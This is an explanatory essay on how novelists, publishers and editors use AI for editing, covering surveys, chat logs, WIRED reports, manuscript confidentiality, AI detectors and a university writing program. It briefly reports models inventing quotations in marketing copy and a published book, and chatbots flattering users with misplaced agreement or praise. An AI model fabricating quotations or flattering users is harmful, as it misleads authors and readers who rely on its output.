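Recruitment may have affected each survey's results. Nine in ten of Collett's novelists have traditional publishers, which normally provide an editor. Self-published authors have to pay for one or do without, so a sample with more of them would probably show more editing with AI. The announcement doesn't explain how Collett recruited the novelists, but a survey about AI is likely to attract people with strong feelings about it.

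Bernoff invited people through Gotham's network, writers' associations, publishing companies and newsletters about the writing business. People reached this way may be more commercially minded than the average novelist and more willing to try AI. Bernoff also excluded anyone who worked fewer than ten hours a week, which would rule out novelists who write only one day a week.

Of the fiction authors in Bernoff's survey who use AI, 60% said it improved the quality of their writing. This is weak evidence that it did, because authors who tried a model and disliked the results have probably stopped using it and so aren't counted. The remaining authors are rating edits they chose to accept, and an author who accepts a bad edit usually thinks it is good. One respondent wrote, "Today alone I edited 5 chapters", but nobody else had judged those chapters.

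Trade surveys are even less specific. Publishers Weekly's *The Publishing Workshops Taking a Red Pen to AI* (2025) reports that 63% of respondents to the magazine's jobs survey said their company used AI in some way. The magazine's *Book Industry Is Divided Over AI Adoption, Says BISG Survey* reports that 46% of individuals used AI for work, in a survey of 559 people across the North American book industry, including librarians, retailers and manufacturers.

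In *AI Working Party progressing research and guidance*, the Institute of Professional Editors, which represents editors in Australia and New Zealand, announced a short survey. It also announced research with the University of Melbourne that compares AI editing software with human editing. The announcement gives no results, but the comparison could be more useful than another count of users.

### Fiction in the chat logs

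Usage logs record what people typed, so they don't depend, as surveys do, on what people remember or are willing to admit. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs that users agreed to share. More than a third involved fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica.

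A small number of heavy users account for much of the fiction, and some asked for versions of the same story for months, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of users write fiction. WildChat's users also reached ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users.

One user returned repeatedly to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' marriage. Over several days, the user made Meredith's scarf magical, changed her school, turned another character's father into a killer and asked for more dialogue. A developmental editor might suggest changes like these, but the user made them in the prompt and ChatGPT then wrote the story again, so nobody had to decide which of the old sentences to keep.

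The one-in-three figure covers conversations that generate fiction, so it doesn't measure how often novelists paste in their own chapters for editing. Even a log of such requests would usually end with the model's reply, so it wouldn't record which suggestions an author then copied into the manuscript on her own computer.

### What staff and authors told WIRED

In October 2026, WIRED published two reports on AI use inside the largest American publishers, based mostly on anonymous testimony. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarizes the first report, for which WIRED spoke to more than two dozen publishing workers. They described using models to email literary agents, write publicity and back-cover copy, and design covers. International Business Times UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face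 Scrutiny* (2026) also describes the uses as marketing and communications, so the report mainly covers tasks other than writing or editing the books.

The WIRED article's most relevant evidence on editing is a claim about HarperCollins. One source said that several editors there had asked to paste full manuscripts into an "open-loop" AI tool, which presumably means one whose provider might keep the text or learn from it. The company's lawyers told them not to. The claim suggests that editors wanted to do this, but not whether any did. HarperCollins did not respond to WIRED.

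A Simon & Schuster spokesperson said that staff may use a limited number of approved tools but don't have to, and that the company prohibits all others. Hachette said it supports AI for "operational purposes" but not for creative uses, which it says include communicating with authors. Employees at both companies and a third publisher nevertheless told WIRED they believed agents were right to suspect that some editors were using AI to write rejection letters.

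Some employees said they had reluctantly started using these tools because layoffs had left them with too much work. One described teams of five or six people handling two or three times as many books as before. If that is accurate, the editors most tempted to use a model may also have the least time to check its output.

The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors* summarizes the second report, which includes anonymous complaints from bestselling authors. One found that the marketing copy for their novel included quotations that weren't in the book, and felt "gaslit" by the publisher after pointing this out. Others suspected that AI had been used for revisions that didn't entirely make sense. Macmillan said its leadership had given no directive to use Google's Gemini for any part of the publishing process, which doesn't rule out employees using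 it on their own initiative.

Anyone with the manuscript could easily have caught the invented quotations by searching for them. They appeared in marketing copy, so they aren't evidence of what happens when a model edits a novel.

In a better-documented case, Rosenbaum (2026) admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the published non-fiction book contained quotations that AI had made up. Rosenbaum counted 26 quotations that failed scrutiny, although the manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. This editing evidently didn't include checking every quotation against its source.

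### Who may show the manuscript to a model

HarperCollins's lawyers had reason to worry, because an author who sends a publisher an unpublished novel hasn't agreed to share it with a technology company. AI Humanist's *Please understand whatever you feed to AI you publish in AI* quotes the literary agent Gordon Wise, who told The Bookseller that editors were uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT to help them read quickly, and that this "seems to have become a widely adopted practice". Wise based this on conversations at the London Book Fair, so his account is informed but secondhand, and it doesn't measure how common the practice is.

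Some agents now try to prevent it by contract. One told WIRED about adding clauses saying that "this material can't be run through an LLM". A clause this broad might also stop a copyeditor from using an ordinary grammar checker that runs on a language model.

Zona Motel's essay *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* quotes a clause from recent Knopf contracts that lets the publisher use the author's work with AI tools the publisher controls. The clause gives indexing, search terms and book-club questions as examples, but introduces them with "including but not limited to", so it could arguably cover editing as well. Knopf belongs to Penguin Random House, which gave its employees an internal ChatGPT tool in 2024.

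A continuity check exposes far more of an unpublished novel than a search for typos, because the model may need the whole book. With the author's agreement, a publisher could run an open model on its own computers instead of sending the manuscript to another company.

### Eleven drafts and no proof

In November 2026, a literary agent dropped a romance novelist after a British publisher ran her manuscript through the AI detector Pangram and became suspicious. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the novelist offered eleven drafts, character notes and plotting plans as evidence that she had written the book, but these didn't remove the suspicion. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she denies using AI and says she also has handwritten notes and research.

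Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, argues that such material proves little about whether a writer used a model. A writer who gives a model all her notes and an unfinished draft, then asks it to repair a plot hole or improve the ending, would also leave many drafts. Suppose Marta enters the kitchen "very angrily" in draft six and with "her green eyes on the clock" in draft seven. The two files show what changed and roughly when, but not whether the author, a friend or a model changed it.

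Drafts can even count against an author. Friedman describes the case of Thélyson Orélien, who was accused of using AI while his novel was on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, a major French literary prize. His Canadian publisher dropped him after finding what Friedman calls evidence of AI use in early versions.

In a third case, Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026 after readers online accused its author of using AI. She denied it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). If her account is right, an author can have a book withdrawn over wording that someone else got from a model. An editing tool's audit record would help only if everyone who worked on the text used that tool and didn't paste in sentences from elsewhere.

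Detectors don't solve this problem. The detector Pangram marks suspicious passages instead of classifying the book as a whole, and Friedman considers it very reliable on long texts. But a detector that wrongly flagged only one human-written manuscript in 1,000 would still put ten honest authors under suspicion for every 10,000 such manuscripts it checked. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the author, a hired editor or a friend had used the model.

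Other detectors are much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them, not including Pangram, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT came out. Some detectors labeled almost none of these texts as AI, and others almost all. Human editing raised the share flagged by the detector LastDE+ from 20% to 27% but lowered the share flagged by MAGE from 17% to 8%. Hiring a copyeditor could therefore make an honest author more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector the publisher uses.

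### A rule for editors and a sequence for students

Those manuscripts came from Wordvice, an academic editing company. The company lets its editors use AI grammar checkers as an extra aid for catching mechanical errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but they may not use AI to rewrite, paraphrase or generate style. Human editors handle word choice and sentence structure, and they must preserve the author's meaning.

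The rule's main strength is that an editor can apply it without judging how good a particular model is. It also keeps the model away from the changes most likely to replace the author's voice. But many grammar checkers now offer rewrites in the same window as corrections, so following the rule means ignoring the rewrites. The company can't easily check from the edited text alone whether editors do this, for the same reason that publishers can't tell who edited a novel.

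The line would also be harder to draw in fiction. "We was" is an objective error in a research paper, but in a novel it may be how a character talks, and a copyeditor who corrected it would change the character.

A summer program for mathematics students at the University of Minnesota Duluth tried letting a model comment before any human editor did. In Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026), in *All Quiet on the AI Front*, the organizers explain how it worked for their ten undergraduates. Each student first wrote and edited a complete paper. A tool that Hodges had built with Claude, and given past student papers to show the program's preferred style, then produced four files of comments:

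1. typos, grammar and clashing notation
2. mathematical steps that looked wrong or suspicious
3. places where the writing was hard to follow
4. advice on the content and organization of the whole paper

The tool never changed the paper. The student decided what to do about each comment, and the revised draft went to human readers, usually an advisor and a visiting mathematician.

Defant and colleagues report that the drafts reaching human readers were noticeably more polished than before, so those readers could concentrate on finer points. In at least one case, the AI tool found a gap in a proof that a person might have needed weeks to find. These are the organizers' impressions of one summer, and there was no comparison group that skipped the AI step.

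They also saw some students ask a model for errors, make the changes and repeat this until it found no more, which replaced the students' own revision instead of supporting it. A model's approval is a poor reason to stop revising, because models gave misplaced praise in tests on short stories. Models could also follow badly explained arguments better than human readers could, so a passage that a model rated as clear might still confuse a mathematician. A novel could have the same problem if the model works out who is speaking in a scene where most readers would be lost.

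Defant and colleagues suggest requiring students to edit as well as they can before they use AI. For a novel, the order of the comments would matter too. The student gets all four files at once, and they cover everything from commas to structure. A novelist who started with the first file could spend a week correcting a chapter, then find a recommendation in the fourth file to cut it.

### Can a model edit a manuscript?

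In *Why AI Can Never Replace a Human Editor*, Bransford (2026), a former literary agent who now edits freelance, describes trying AI on his own writing and finding that it caught only problems he could have spotted himself. He argues that it pushes writers towards the average and smooths away their voice. He also objects that writers can't weigh its advice as they would a person's. His clients know his background and principles and can discount his opinion accordingly, but they don't know where a model's advice comes from.

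Finally, he complains that models flatter people. He told several chatbots that the chef Anthony Bourdain sounded like Foghorn Leghorn, a cartoon rooster with a Southern drawl. Gemini called this "a surprisingly common observation", and ChatGPT said it could hear the resemblance.

The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Models shift people's prose in a consistent direction, even when told to preserve the writer's voice. Whether they flatter depends on the model. In the tests with damaged stories, GPT-3.5 gave praise far more freely than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chatting about a cartoon rooster is also very different from reviewing a manuscript. Bransford earns his living from the service he is defending, but that also means he knows what a good edit involves.

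Some copy editors share his view. One in Bernoff's survey, who uses AI sometimes, complained that it turns an author's voice into "corporate-friendly garbage".

Stan, by contrast, argues in *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot* that AI gives aspiring novelists editorial input they have long struggled to get. Some fiction authors in Bernoff's survey were just as enthusiastic. One has ideas faster than they can organize them and uses AI to keep track of them for later.

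Bransford and Stan could both be right, because they are comparing AI with different things. Bransford compares it with an experienced professional editor, but a first-time novelist who can't afford one may be choosing between a model and no editor. The model's advice could be worse than a professional's and still help her, unless it leads her to ruin a good chapter.

Surveys, logs and news reports can't show how often that happens, because they rarely include an independent judgment of the edits people accepted. News reports leave out nearly all the edits that worked, because routine corrections aren't newsworthy. They also miss the bad edits that nobody noticed.

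Experience probably also affects the answer. An experienced novelist can ignore a suggestion that would make her narrator less distinctive, but a beginner may take it for professional advice. Defant and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where an expert may quickly find the gap in an AI-written proof, while a novice could spend a week checking the details before finding it.
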